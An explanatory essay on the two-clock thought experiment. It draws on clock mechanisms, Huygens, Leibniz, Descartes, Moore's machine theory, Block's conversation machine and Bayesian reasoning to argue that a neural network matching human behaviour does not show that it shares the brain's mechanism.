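# The two-clock example: why matching behaviour does not show a shared mechanism

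## What is the two-clock example, and why might the clocks agree?

The two-clock example is a thought experiment about how much we can learn from a thing's behaviour. Two clocks show the same time, but one runs on gears and a pendulum and the other on a quartz crystal and a microchip. Nobody could tell them apart from the front, and opening the first would reveal nothing about the parts of the second. The example matters for artificial intelligence because researchers often find that an AI system matches a person, a brain or another AI system and conclude that the two work in the same way, which would be a false conclusion about the clocks.

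Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, describe a version with two mantelpiece clocks that look identical, one clockwork and one digital. They use it to criticise reasoning in cognitive computational neuroscience, where researchers build computer models of the mind and compare them with human behaviour and brain recordings. Many of these models are neural networks, artificial systems of simple connected units that are trained by adjusting the strength of the connections. Guest and Martin argue that when a network's output or internal activity correlates with human data, papers in the field tend to move towards claiming that the network does what humans do. They call this inference a logical fallacy, and the clocks are their plainest illustration of it. Both clocks show the time, but looking at one does not reveal what is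 inside the other. Their drawing shows a single clock face with two possible insides, a set of cogs and a microchip.

Guest and Martin then reverse the example, so that the clockwork clock is the natural thing under study and the digital clock is the scientist's computer model of it. The model gets the position of the hands right at every moment, but a scientist who used its circuit diagram to describe the natural clock's insides would be wrong about everything except the behaviour. They also offer a mock argument from analogy: digital clocks display the time; clockwork clocks display the time and need winding by hand; therefore digital clocks need winding by hand.

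Guest and Martin allow that a model that matches human behaviour might be exactly like human cognition, but the match alone does not justify saying so. They also admit that clocks are an easy case. An engineer knows what a clock is supposed to do, but nobody has a specification of the brain, so even the claim that a model and a brain do the same thing depends on theory and incomplete data.

### Inside the two clocks

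Every clock counts a regular event of known frequency, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Timekeeping and clocks FAQs*. The two clocks on the mantelpiece count very different events.

A raised weight or a wound spring powers a pendulum clock. *Huygens's clocks* (Bennett, Schatz and colleagues, 2002) describes how the weight drives the mechanism. As the weight sinks, it turns a chain of gears, the going train, which ends in a toothed wheel called the scape wheel. A catch called the escapement stops the weight from dropping straight to the bottom of the case. The escapement moves with the pendulum and alternately blocks and releases the scape wheel, so the wheel advances in equal small steps. The wheel also gives the pendulum a slight kick through the escapement to make up for the energy lost to friction. A separate set of gears, the motion work, carries the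 scape wheel's steps to the hands.

The falling weight keeps the pendulum swinging with tiny kicks. Christiaan Huygens, the Dutch scientist who invented the pendulum clock in 1657, used weights that Bennett and colleagues put at about 10 kilograms. Falling one metre, such a weight supplies around 100 joules, which has to last some 250,000 full swings, or about three days. Each swing gets 0.0004 joules, less than 1 per cent of the energy in the moving pendulum, so the pendulum still sets the pace.

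What pace it sets depends mainly on its length. For small swings, the time for one full swing, there and back, is

T = 2π√(L/g)

where L is the length of the pendulum and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared. A pendulum 0.994 metres long gives T = 2 seconds, one second each way, and the gears count those seconds.

A quartz clock with hands runs on a battery. Quartz vibrates when a voltage acts on it, and an electronic circuit keeps a small crystal vibrating 32,768 times a second. That number is fifteen 2s multiplied together (2¹⁵), which is a large part of its appeal, according to the Horological Journal (2023). The clock's chip contains a counter with fifteen stages, each of which sends on one pulse for every two it receives. The first stage turns 32,768 pulses a second into 16,384, the second turns those into 8,192, and the fifteenth delivers one pulse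 a second.

That one pulse a second goes to a coil of wire beside a small permanent magnet, the rotor, which can turn. The current makes the coil magnetic, which turns the rotor by one step. The next pulse runs through the coil in the opposite direction and turns the rotor another step the same way as before. Gears connect the rotor to the second, minute and hour hands.

### Same function, different mechanism

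A handful of terms make the comparison easier to state.

A system's *behaviour* is its externally observable outputs for given inputs, including their timing. For a clock, this is mostly the position of the hands over time.

The *function* of a system or part is its role, described by its inputs and outputs but not by how it turns one into the other. Guest and Martin give the example of addition. "Children perform addition" describes a function without specifying whether a child does the sum mentally or uses a calculator. The pendulum and the crystal share a function because each supplies a regular beat for the rest of the clock to count.

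*Mechanism* means the parts of a system and the causal interactions among them that produce its behaviour. One clock's mechanism includes a weight, gears, an escapement and a pendulum, while the other's includes a battery, a crystal, a counter and a rotor.

A system's *causal structure* is the pattern of which parts would change if someone deliberately altered others. The two clocks differ in causal structure because lengthening the first clock's pendulum would slow its hands, while the second clock has no pendulum.

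*Multiple realisability* is the thesis that different kinds of physical system can produce the same kind of function or mental state. Guest and Martin treat the clocks as a typical example. Philosophers dispute how far the thesis holds.

Both clocks have gears, which turn the hour hand once for every twelve turns of the minute hand and can work in much the same way behind either dial. The clocks might therefore share a mechanism for moving the hour hand, even though they keep the beat by different mechanisms. So Guest and Martin go a little too far when they write that the clockwork and digital versions have no mechanistic similarity, at least if the digital one has hands. The same one-second pulses can feed a liquid-crystal display instead, according to Explain that Stuff's *Quartz watches and clocks*, a popular-science page. The digital clock would then need no gears, but the two clocks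 would no longer look alike.

We can't say whether two systems share a mechanism until we specify which part we are comparing and at what grain, meaning how finely we describe a function or mechanism. For the clocks, the natural part to compare is the one that keeps time, and that part clearly differs between them.

### Why two clocks agree

It seems odd that two clocks with such different mechanisms agree, because clocks do not agree by default. Bennett and colleagues report that before Huygens, a typical clock varied by about 15 minutes a day, so two clocks set together at noon might be far apart by the next noon. Well-adjusted pendulum clocks of the 1660s reduced this variation to about 15 seconds a day. Agreement that lasts for months therefore needs an explanation, and there are several possible ones.

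One possible explanation is that the clocks influence each other, which physicists call coupling. Huygens found a case in 1665 with two of his new clocks. In *Oeuvres complètes. Tome V. Correspondance 1664-1665*, he reports that they hung side by side, a foot or two apart, and that their pendulums beat together without ever drifting. When he deliberately knocked them out of step, they returned to it within half an hour, with the pendulums swinging towards each other and away again. When he hung the clocks fifteen feet apart, they differed by five seconds after a day. He concluded that a kind of "sympathy" between the clocks had kept them in step, and he attributed it to faint movements of the air.

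The same letter already gave a reason to doubt that the air was responsible, because a board three feet square placed between the clocks had made no difference. A correspondent advised Huygens not to blame the air, or anything else, until he was quite sure. When Huygens wrote about the sympathy again, he had a better explanation. Each clock hung from a wooden bar four feet long, and both bars rested on the same two chairs. The swinging pendulums shook the chairs too slightly for him to notice, and the shaking acted back on the pendulums until they fell into step. After that the chairs stood still, and any clock that began to drift caused a small movement that brought it back. In a later note Huygens conceded that the cause he had first given was false but that the effect was as he had described it. He had known for certain that the clocks agreed and were somehow connected, but he had been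 wrong about how.

In later experiments, Bennett and colleagues mounted two spring-wound pendulum clocks on a beam and put the beam on a low-friction cart. The clocks synchronised when their natural frequencies differed by 0.0009 cycles a second, but not when swapping their pendulum bobs raised the difference to 0.0045 cycles a second. The clocks' natural frequencies had to be close already for the cart to synchronise them. That need not hold for every arrangement. Dilão (2008), in *On the problem of synchronization of identical dynamical systems*, found in a mathematical model that clocks with different parameters can synchronise too, at a period different from the ones they keep alone.

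Coupling does not make clocks accurate either. Peña Ramirez, Olvera and colleagues (2016), in *The sympathy of two pendulum clocks*, joined two monumental pendulum clocks through a wooden structure. The pendulums synchronised, this time swinging in the same direction, and both clocks became slow and inaccurate. Comparing the clocks only with each other would not have revealed this.

Coupling probably does not explain why the two clocks on the mantelpiece agree. A one-metre pendulum completes half a cycle a second and the crystal completes 32,768, so it is hard to see how a shared shelf could synchronise them.

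Clocks can also agree because something outside keeps correcting them. If a householder resets two clocks every morning, they will agree just after the reset, however badly they run. A broadcast time signal corrects radio-controlled clocks in a similar way, which keeps them in agreement with an atomic clock. Sellers often call these radio-controlled clocks atomic clocks, and one advertisement said its "Atomic Watch" would lose a second every 20 million years. Lombardi, in *How Accurate is a Radio Controlled Clock?*, rejects the label as false because the oscillator inside is a quartz crystal. The advertisers wrote as if a clock that agrees with an atomic clock were built like one, or hoped their customers would think so, which is the thought experiment's mistake made with actual clocks.

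The remaining explanation is that someone set both clocks once and each has kept accurate time independently since. The longer they stay in agreement, the more accurate they must be. Huygens's clocks drifted apart by five seconds a day when separated, which would put them a minute apart after twelve days. If two unconnected clocks stay within a few seconds of each other for a month without being adjusted, their makers must both have come very close to the same standard, though they may have used quite different methods.

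Correction and independent accuracy both have rough counterparts in AI. Training a neural network to reproduce human answers is much like resetting a clock. The training procedure compares each output with the human one and adjusts the network, regardless of how people arrive at their answers. A network and an animal that have independently learned to tell cats from dogs are more like two accurate clocks. In both cases, the cause of the match would be present whether or not their internal mechanisms were alike.

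### Leibniz's clocks

The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz drew up the same list of explanations in 1696, for a different purpose. He wanted to know why mind and body correspond, given that he thought they were entirely different substances. For example, the mind feels pain when a pin pricks the hand, and the arm goes up when the mind decides to raise it. He compared mind and body to two clocks that agree perfectly. Either the clocks influence each other, he wrote, or a skilful workman constantly corrects them, or their maker built both so well that they will always agree.

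Leibniz then replaced the clocks with soul and body and ruled out the first two options. He rejected influence because he could not conceive of material particles passing from one substance to the other. The workman represented occasionalism, the doctrine that God brings mind and body into line on every occasion, and Leibniz thought it absurd to invoke a miracle for such an ordinary matter. That left his own view, pre-established harmony, which holds that God made soul and body so that each follows only its own laws and yet always agrees with the other.

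The example has been poorly received as an argument for that view. Scott, in *Leibniz and the Two Clocks*, points out that people would normally call two clocks that keep the same time unrelated, so the comparison seems to suit the occasionalists better than Leibniz. Arnold Geulincx, the philosopher most often associated with the example, was himself an occasionalist. Leibniz's elimination of the alternatives is also weaker than it looks. He ruled out mutual influence because he could not imagine how it would work. Huygens could not at first correctly explain how his clocks influenced each other either, but he found out that they did by moving one of them across the room.

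The list survives these objections because it doesn't depend on theology. In the version Scott quotes, the workman can make even poor clocks agree by constantly correcting them, so their agreement is almost no evidence of how good they are, let alone how they are built. Leibniz took it for granted that soul and body differ and asked what connected them; he never inferred from their agreement that they must be alike inside. In the debate about AI, by contrast, the connection is usually clear, either the training data or the shared task, and the dispute is over whether the systems are alike inside.

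### Common causes

Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, generalised the idea that agreement needs explaining. Hofer-Szabó, in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*, quotes one of his examples, in which both lamps in a room suddenly go out. Both bulbs are unlikely to have burned out at the same moment by chance, so people look for a blown fuse or some other break in the power supply the lamps share.

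The principle, from Reichenbach's posthumous 1956 book *The Direction of Time*, applies to two events A and B that occur together more often than they would by chance, so that P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B). In the formulation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), if neither event causes the other, they have a common cause that makes them conditionally independent. Once someone knows whether the common cause occurred, learning about A gives no further information about B.

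Suppose, using invented numbers, that a householder remembers to correct both clocks in half of all weeks. Each clock has a 0.9 chance of being right on Monday in a week when he remembers, and a 0.2 chance in a week when he forgets. Within either kind of week, the clocks go wrong independently of each other. Over all weeks, each clock is then right with probability 0.55. If the clocks were also independent over all weeks, both would be right in 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30 per cent, of weeks. Instead, both are right in 42.5 per cent. The householder accounts for the whole correlation, because within each kind of week both clocks are right only as often as independent clocks would be, with probability 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9) when he remembers and 0.04 (0.2 × 0.2) when he forgets.

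Philosophers have not settled when the principle holds, and according to an earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it does not seem to be valid everywhere. The encyclopedia's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* says that not every factor that passes the probability test counts as a common cause. Even if we accept the principle without reservation, it only lets us infer from the correlation something about the two clocks' history, not how they are built. The calculation about the householder is the same whether both clocks are clockwork, both are quartz, or there is one of each.

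Someone who sees two clocks agree can make two different errors. The first is to infer that one clock drives the other. Two good clocks in separate houses can agree without any connection, even if they are identical and came off the same production line. The second error is to infer that the clocks are built alike. A buyer makes this error by assuming that an "atomic" watch is built like an atomic clock, when it only follows one by radio signal. Knowing whether two clocks are connected therefore doesn't settle whether they are built alike.

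Sometimes the clocks agree partly because they have the same parts, as when two clocks of the same model are set at the same moment and keep close to the same time. But they could also agree because they affect each other through the chairs that support them, because a householder keeps correcting them, or because two makers each built a clock that measures seconds accurately.

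## Can behaviour alone reveal the mechanism behind it?

René Descartes used a pair of clocks to discuss how much a physicist can know, half a century before Leibniz compared mind and body to two clocks. In *Principles of Philosophy* (1644; English version 2008), Descartes tried to explain the whole material world by the shape, size, position and motion of particles, most of them too small to see. In section 204 of Part IV, he raised an objection to this method. A craftsman can make two clocks that keep time equally well and look the same from outside, even though their wheels are arranged quite differently. God could likewise have produced everything we see in countless ways, and no human could tell which one he chose.

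Descartes accepted that a proposed cause could produce the right effects without being the real one. He wrote that he would be satisfied if the causes he proposed agreed with all the phenomena of nature, whether or not they were the real ones. He reasoned that medicine and mechanics aim at observable effects, so imagined causes that gave the right effects would be as useful as the real ones.

Descartes partly withdrew this concession in the next section. He gave the example of someone who receives a coded letter and tries replacing each character with the next one in the alphabet. If this produces Latin words, the reader won't doubt that he has found the key, even though the writer could have meant something else. Descartes called this moral certainty, meaning enough certainty for the conduct of life. He thought his physics was at least morally certain, because so many phenomena followed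 from so few principles.

Descartes's explanation of magnets is a reason for caution about inferring a mechanism from behaviour. He held that streams of grooved particles flow through passages in iron and in the earth. He used them to explain why a magnet's poles turn towards the earth's poles and why a magnet broken in two has new poles at the break. Magnets do behave in those ways, but the particles don't exist.

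In *The Evolution of Physics* (1938), the physicists Einstein and Infeld compare the scientist to a man trying to understand a watch he cannot open. He sees the hands move and hears the ticking, and if he is ingenious he can think of a mechanism that would account for everything he observes, but he can never be quite sure it is the only one that would.

Einstein and Infeld agree with Descartes up to this point, but they add that the man can't even imagine what comparing his picture with the real mechanism would mean. Descartes never doubted that God had used one particular method. Einstein and Infeld keep only the scientist's belief that, as his knowledge grows, his picture will become simpler and explain more of what he observes. He may call the ideal limit of that process the objective truth.

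Their watch stands for nature as a whole, which nobody can open. The stricter conclusion doesn't carry over to a household clock or a neural network, because a householder can take the back off the clock and a researcher can read every connection strength in the network. The milder conclusion still applies to both, since several mechanisms may fit everything an observer sees and hears while the case stays shut. Even the ticking may not help much, because the pendulum clock and the quartz clock on the mantelpiece both tick once a second.

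### What a closed box gives away

In *Gedanken-experiments* (thought experiments) *on Sequential Machines*, the American mathematician Edward Moore (1956) worked out how much stays hidden from an experimenter who can choose a simple machine's inputs and read its outputs but cannot look inside. Each machine has a finite number of internal states. At each step, it shows an output that depends only on its current state. It then receives an input, and the current state and the input together determine its next state.

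If two states of a machine would give the same outputs whatever inputs followed, an experimenter could never tell them apart, so a designer could merge them without changing the machine's behaviour. Merging every group of such states and removing any state the machine can never reach gives the minimal machine, the smallest one with that behaviour. All machines that behave alike reduce to the same minimal machine, apart from the names of the states.

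Behaviour does reveal something about a device's internal states. Let x and y be two sequences of past inputs. If some continuation z leads to different outputs after x than after y, the device must have been in different states when z began. If every continuation leads to the same outputs after both, the states may have been the same or different. Knowing a device's outputs for every possible input sequence therefore shows which past inputs it must distinguish, but not how it does so.

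A clock with a second hand and a twelve-hour dial must have at least 43,200 distinguishable states, one for every second in twelve hours, whether its state lies in the angles of its gears or in the bits of a digital counter. Anyone watching the dial can work out this minimum without learning how the clock stores its state.

"Complete behaviour" is a demanding requirement, though, because it covers every possible sequence of inputs. Moore proved that no finite experiment can single out an unknown machine from all possible ones. However long the experiment, a different machine could give the same outputs throughout and behave differently afterwards.

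The experimenter can learn more from a machine's behaviour by knowing in advance how many states it has. If it has n states, a test of length n − 1 is enough to separate any two states that can be separated at all. The first reading must sort the states into at least two groups, or no later reading will. Each further reading either splits a group or ends the splitting for good. Since n states can form at most n groups, n − 1 readings are enough. Two machines with at most n states each can be compared by treating them as one machine with at most 2n states, which raises the limit to 2n − 1.

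### Three machines that tell odd from even

Three small machines illustrate the theorem. Each reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

Machine A stores one bit, which is either "even" or "odd". The bit starts at "even", flips at every 1 and stays the same at every 0.

Machine B counts the 1s modulo 4, so its count runs 0, 1, 2, 3 and then returns to 0. It reports "even" when the count is 0 or 2 and "odd" when the count is 1 or 3.

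Machine C looks up the string it receives in a table instead of counting. Its maker wrote the table, which lists every string of up to 20 bits with the right answer beside it.

If all three receive the string 1101, A goes from "even" to "odd", back to "even", stays there for the 0 and ends at "odd". B's count goes from 0 to 1, then 2, stays at 2 for the 0 and ends at 3, so B also reports "odd". C looks up the entry for 1101, which is "odd".

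A and B are fully behaviourally equivalent. They agree on every string, because subtracting four never changes whether a number is odd or even. But B keeps a distinction that A lacks. B's count is 2 after two 1s and 0 after four, while A is at "even" both times.

| B's count | B's report | Count after a 0 | Count after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | even | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | odd | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | even | 2 | 3 |
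| 3 | odd | 3 | 0 |

We can find B's minimal machine by checking which of its four counts can be merged. Counts 0 and 2 both give the report "even". An input of 0 leaves each count unchanged, and an input of 1 moves them to 1 and 3, which both give "odd". Another 1 moves those to 2 and 0, which both give "even" again. No input string can produce different reports from 0 and 2, or from 1 and 3, so the four states merge into two. The resulting machine is A, which switches between "even" and "odd" at every 1.

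C matches the other two only as far as its table goes. There are two strings of one bit, four of two bits and so on, so the table needs

2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2²⁰ = 2²¹ − 2 = 2,097,150 entries.

If C receives a 21st bit, its table has no matching entry. Covering 21-bit strings would take another 2,097,152 entries, more than the table already holds.

Suppose an experimenter has two closed boxes and knows that neither has more than four states. With n = 4, Moore's limit of 2n − 1 is 7, so she can test both boxes on all 128 strings of seven bits, restarting them each time and reading the report after every bit. If the reports always match, the boxes will agree on strings of any length. A and B pass this test. C would pass it too, but would stop reporting at the 21st bit. The guarantee doesn't cover C, because its table has two million entries and it may have a separate state for each one. The guarantee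 depends on the experimenter knowing the size of the boxes, and she can't learn that from the 128 tests.

A longer test that caught C's failure would not show that C contains a table either. C's future behaviour depends only on the length of the string so far and whether its number of 1s is odd or even. C's minimal machine therefore has 42 states, made up of a starting state, 40 states for the odd and even cases at each length from 1 to 20, and one state for strings that are too long. A device that flipped a bit at every 1 and stopped after 20 inputs would behave exactly like C without storing any answers.

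### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that does for conversation what C does for strings of bits. He was arguing against a view inspired by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. On that view, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Block's machine was meant to have that capacity without any intelligence.

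Block's programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which at least one party's contributions make sense. To keep the replies convincing, they might write whatever his Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types an opening sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth, and so on until the hour is up. Block also describes a more efficient version, a branching tree in which the programmers store one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point.

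According to Block, this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man seems brilliant, but the grandmasters thought of all his good moves. In the same way, if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. Philosophers still argue over what the example implies about minds, but it also bears on what a judge can learn from behaviour, since she could talk to the machine for an hour and find nothing in its replies to show that they came from a tape.

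The obvious objection is that nobody could build it. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences, and supposes, arbitrarily, as he admits, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible sequences. Physicists usually estimate that the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ particles.

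Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. He compares their conception of intelligence to a definition of life that implies that paper clips are alive. That implication would refute the definition even if nobody had a better one.

He also suggests a version of the machine might be physically possible. Matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, so that a tape of any length would fit inside a head. More practically, the programmers could restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, or use the tree, which avoids a lot of duplication. They could also imitate an ordinary person, who gets bored and misreads things, and fill gaps with tricks from Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which passed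 for a psychiatrist in short exchanges by picking out key words.

These savings are far too small. If the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, Block's figures give the tree about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, even without counting judges who type nonsense. A machine that relied mostly on tricks might get through an hour with an easy-going judge, but it would no longer reply sensibly to whatever anyone said.

Block's answer therefore works against a definition of intelligence, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how an actual machine works. That person can use the fact that Block's complete list is physically impossible. If a system holds sensible hour-long conversations on any subject the judge chooses, she knows without opening it that it isn't searching the list. The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to the parity machines. A table for strings of up to 100 bits would need about 2.5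 × 10³⁰ entries, so a box that answers correctly for any hundred-bit string is not working from a full table. This conclusion depends on both the box's behaviour and a limit on how much a box can store.

Critics have also objected to the time limit, which the programmers have to know in advance, and suggested letting the test run for a random time. Block replies that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a Turing test lasting 500 years. The critic can say that people could go on for ever if death, boredom and limited memory didn't get in the way, whereas the machine would still run out of tape. Block agrees, but says the critic can only describe what people could do under those conditions by referring to the internal mechanisms that process language and what they would do with more memory.

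Block gives a similar answer to those who would add to the definition a requirement that sensible replies be produced without explosive growth in the search. Any such condition is about internal processing, so anyone who adds it has accepted his main point. He also argues that the condition wouldn't rule out every strange mechanism. He imagines a computer that works out what a person would type by calculating the paths of all the elementary particles in that person's body. If it could do this for an hour, it might do it for a decade with the same apparatus, because it would only be solving the same equations. Perhaps nobody will ever build such a computer, but the example shows that a judge who has ruled out stored replies still has more than one possible mechanism left.

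*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's example. It argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of the nature of its internal processes. If that is right, the judge has better evidence than Block allows. The argument does not apply to A and B, which behave the same way for every string.

### Pictures or descriptions in the mind

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with real data in the 1970s, in a dispute over mental imagery. In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether both depicted the same object from different angles. Answer times rose steadily from about one second when the objects had the same orientation to more than four seconds when they were 180 degrees apart. It looked as if people were turning a picture in their heads at a constant speed.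 Other psychologists thought the mind stores images as descriptions, much like a list of statements about what is where.

John Anderson (1978), in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavioural data could not decide between pictorial and propositional accounts of mental imagery. He pointed out that an experiment always tests a representation together with the processes that work on it, so a theorist who changes one can adjust the other to compensate.

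A capital L has a long arm pointing up and a short arm pointing right. On the picture theory, the mind turns a picture of the L clockwise by 90 degrees and finds the long arm pointing right and the short arm pointing down. On the description theory, the mind stores the statements "long arm up, short arm right" and applies a rule that changes "up" to "right" and "right" to "down", so both theories predict the same answer.

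The construction works quite generally. Let P be any process on pictures, such as a rotation, and let f translate each picture into a description, with different descriptions for different pictures. Then define a process on descriptions by

P* = f ∘ P ∘ f⁻¹

which, read from right to left, means turning the description back into a picture, applying P and describing the result. P* always ends with a description of the picture that P would have produced. The mind on this theory needn't go through the three steps, and the rule for the letter L doesn't. It only has to get the same result by some route. The translation must not lose any distinction that later behaviour depends on, which is the same demand that Moore's theorem makes on the states of a machine.

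Hayes-Roth (1979), in *Distinguishing Theories of Representation*, and Pylyshyn (1979), in *Validating Computational Models*, objected that the choice was less open than Anderson had claimed. Besides predicting the right answers, a theory should predict how long they take, need no more memory and speed than a brain could have, and be believable as an account of something that exists.

Timing does narrow the choice. The rule for the letter L takes one step, and a rule for a half-turn could too, so the plain description theory doesn't explain why a half-turn should take longer. Its defender can say that the mind stores the orientation as a number and changes it one degree at a time. That matches the measured times, but only because the theorist added the small steps to match them. The picture theory has a similar weakness, since its defender must explain why the mind turns the picture gradually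 instead of redrawing it in the new position at once.

The parity machines illustrate these constraints. Suppose C searches its table from the top, shortest strings first, at a million entries a second. It answers one-bit strings immediately but takes about one to two seconds to answer a 20-bit string, long enough to notice with a stopwatch, because it must first search 1,048,574 shorter entries. C's maker could remove the delay by using each string as the address of its answer, so that C goes straight to the answer, or could slow A down to match C. A memory limit is harder to get around, because C's table takes up about 262 kilobytes even at one bit per answer, and a chip with one kilobyte of memory can't hold it.

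Neither constraint separates A from B. B needs two bits of memory where A needs one, and it can answer just as quickly. That leaves plausibility, which favours A, because an engineer would have no reason to track four counts when two will do. The argument is weaker for a brain or a trained network, since no engineer has removed the unnecessary parts from either. Anderson thought physiological evidence might settle the question about images. To tell A from B, someone would likewise have to open the box and change what is stored there. Changing the stored bit in A reverses every later answer, but changing the count in B from 0 to 2 does not affect any answer.

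## Is matching behaviour evidence of a shared mechanism?

Two machines can give the same answers in every test and still work differently. Matching behaviour therefore cannot prove a shared mechanism, though it might make one more likely. Most of Guest and Martin's criticism is aimed at treating a match as proof.

### The argument in logical form

Guest and Martin reconstruct the reasoning they find in cognitive computational neuroscience like this:

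1. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, it does what humans do.
2. This model correlates with human behaviour or brain data.
3. Therefore, this model does what humans do.

The argument is a modus ponens, a valid form, so its conclusion must be true if both premises are. Guest and Martin reject the first premise. They doubt that anyone would defend it if asked, since all sorts of things correlate with brain data. They cite a cautionary paper about neurons in the mouse brain whose activity correlated with the price of a cryptocurrency.

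The claim that a model "does what humans do" is ambiguous. If it means only that the model performs the same function, a good match comes close to showing that. Guest and Martin mean that the model also uses the same mechanism, because the field's stated aim is to find the mechanisms by which brains produce thought and behaviour.

They test the first premise by its contrapositive, which is that a model that doesn't do what humans do won't correlate with human data. In one adversarial image, an engineer changes a photograph of a panda in ways no person would notice, and a network whose labels usually match people's now labels it a gibbon. The network correlates with human judgements but doesn't do what humans do, so it is a counterexample to the first premise.

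According to Guest and Martin, researchers count matching behaviour as evidence that a network works the way people do, but they seldom count a mismatch as evidence against it. When a network makes a mistake that people don't, they say that it needs different training or a different design, or that there is something human about the mistake after all. They are just as lenient when a network's memory is better than a human's.

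Guest and Martin would reverse the first premise to "if the model does what people do, it correlates with human data". This is much easier to believe, but the conclusion no longer follows from it. Inferring Q from "if Q, then P" and "P" is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. For example, a working pendulum clock shows the right time, but a clock that shows the right time may be quartz.

It is less clear how many researchers commit the fallacy. Guest and Martin mainly claim that the wording of many papers leaves room for it, and they acknowledge that some researchers write only that a model "may provide a good analog" of the human system. Their criticism is fair to researchers who treat a correlation as an explanation, but it has less force against those who call a match suggestive. To assess that weaker claim, we need to know how strongly a match supports a shared mechanism.

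### Bismuth and wax

Guest and Martin's mock proof that digital clocks need winding has the same form as an argument people make seriously about neural networks. The argument is that networks correlate with brain scans, that brains also correlate with brain scans and contain the biological mechanisms of cognition, and that networks therefore contain those mechanisms too.

Both are arguments from analogy, which infer that two things alike in some respects are alike in another. Some arguments of this kind are perfectly good. To separate the good from the bad, Guest and Martin turn to the philosopher of science John Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, who asks why these two inferences differ so much in strength:

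- Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do.

The inferences about bismuth and wax have exactly the same form, so their form can't explain why chemists make the first without hesitation and nobody should make the second. Norton's explanation is that bismuth is an element, and samples of an element are generally uniform in their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. He says "generally" because some elements, such as sulphur, have several forms with different melting points. Norton argues that restricting the general rule to uniform kinds of thing wouldn't repair it, because without facts about particular substances "uniform" just means "the kind of thing for which the rule works". He concludes that inductions are justified by facts about their subject rather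 than by a universal rule.

Clocks fit this account well. In the 1660s, someone who heard that a household clock kept time to within 15 seconds a day could safely have inferred that it had a pendulum, because no other kind of household clock was nearly as accurate. The same inference would be foolish today because clockmakers now have other ways to achieve that accuracy.

Guest and Martin use Norton to argue that nothing yet justifies drawing conclusions about the brain's mechanisms from a network's match, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour (multiple realisability), which makes the analogy unsafe, and because nobody knows what the brain's mechanisms are. But if logical form can't make an induction good, then affirming the consequent isn't enough to make one bad. Someone who suspects a blown fuse when both lamps in a room go out is affirming the consequent, and the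 suspicion is reasonable.

Guest and Martin accept much of this. They say in a footnote that they don't recommend applying deductive rules to inductive problems. They also allow abduction, or inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence if it were true. They note that abduction has the same form as affirming the consequent. But they caution that it only works when there are good explanations to choose from, and they suspect the field may not have any yet.

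Steel (2005), in *The Facts of the Matter*, argues against Norton that the main disputes about induction are about what standards and aims an inference should have, not about material facts. Some of the disagreement about networks may also be about standards and aims. Two researchers could agree on every measurement and still differ over how much evidence they need before they say that a network works like a brain.

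### How much a match is worth

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what the strength of a match depends on. Let S mean that two systems share a mechanism and M that their behaviour matches. Then

P(S | M) = P(M | S) × P(S) / [P(M | S) × P(S) + P(M | not S) × P(not S)]

Here P(S) is the prior probability of a shared mechanism, before anyone compares the behaviour, and P(S | M) is its probability after a match.

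The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that the prior is 0.2 and that systems which share a mechanism match with probability 0.9. (It isn't 1, because two pendulum clocks will disagree if someone has adjusted one of them badly.) If systems with different mechanisms match with probability 0.6, then

P(S | M) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 0.27

so the match has raised the probability of a shared mechanism only from 0.20 to 0.27. The table shows how much depends on that 0.6.

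| Chance of a match if the mechanisms differ | Probability of a shared mechanism after a match | Probability of a shared mechanism after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Matching behaviour is strong evidence of a shared mechanism if systems with different mechanisms almost never behave alike. It is almost no evidence if such systems match 85 per cent of the time, as they might when someone has built one to imitate the other.

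The last column is relevant to Guest and Martin's complaint about adversarial images. If a match on a test would raise the probability of a shared mechanism, a mismatch on that test must lower it. A researcher may reply that a network with our mechanism might still misread the altered panda because its training was different. That's reasonable, but it means the 0.9 should be lower for that test, so a success on the same images would also have been weaker evidence.

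The prior matters as well. If it were 0.02 instead of 0.2, a match that different mechanisms produce only 5 per cent of the time would raise the probability of a shared mechanism to about 0.27, not 0.82. Someone who starts out thinking it very unlikely that silicon networks work like brains can therefore accept that a match is good evidence and still not believe the conclusion.

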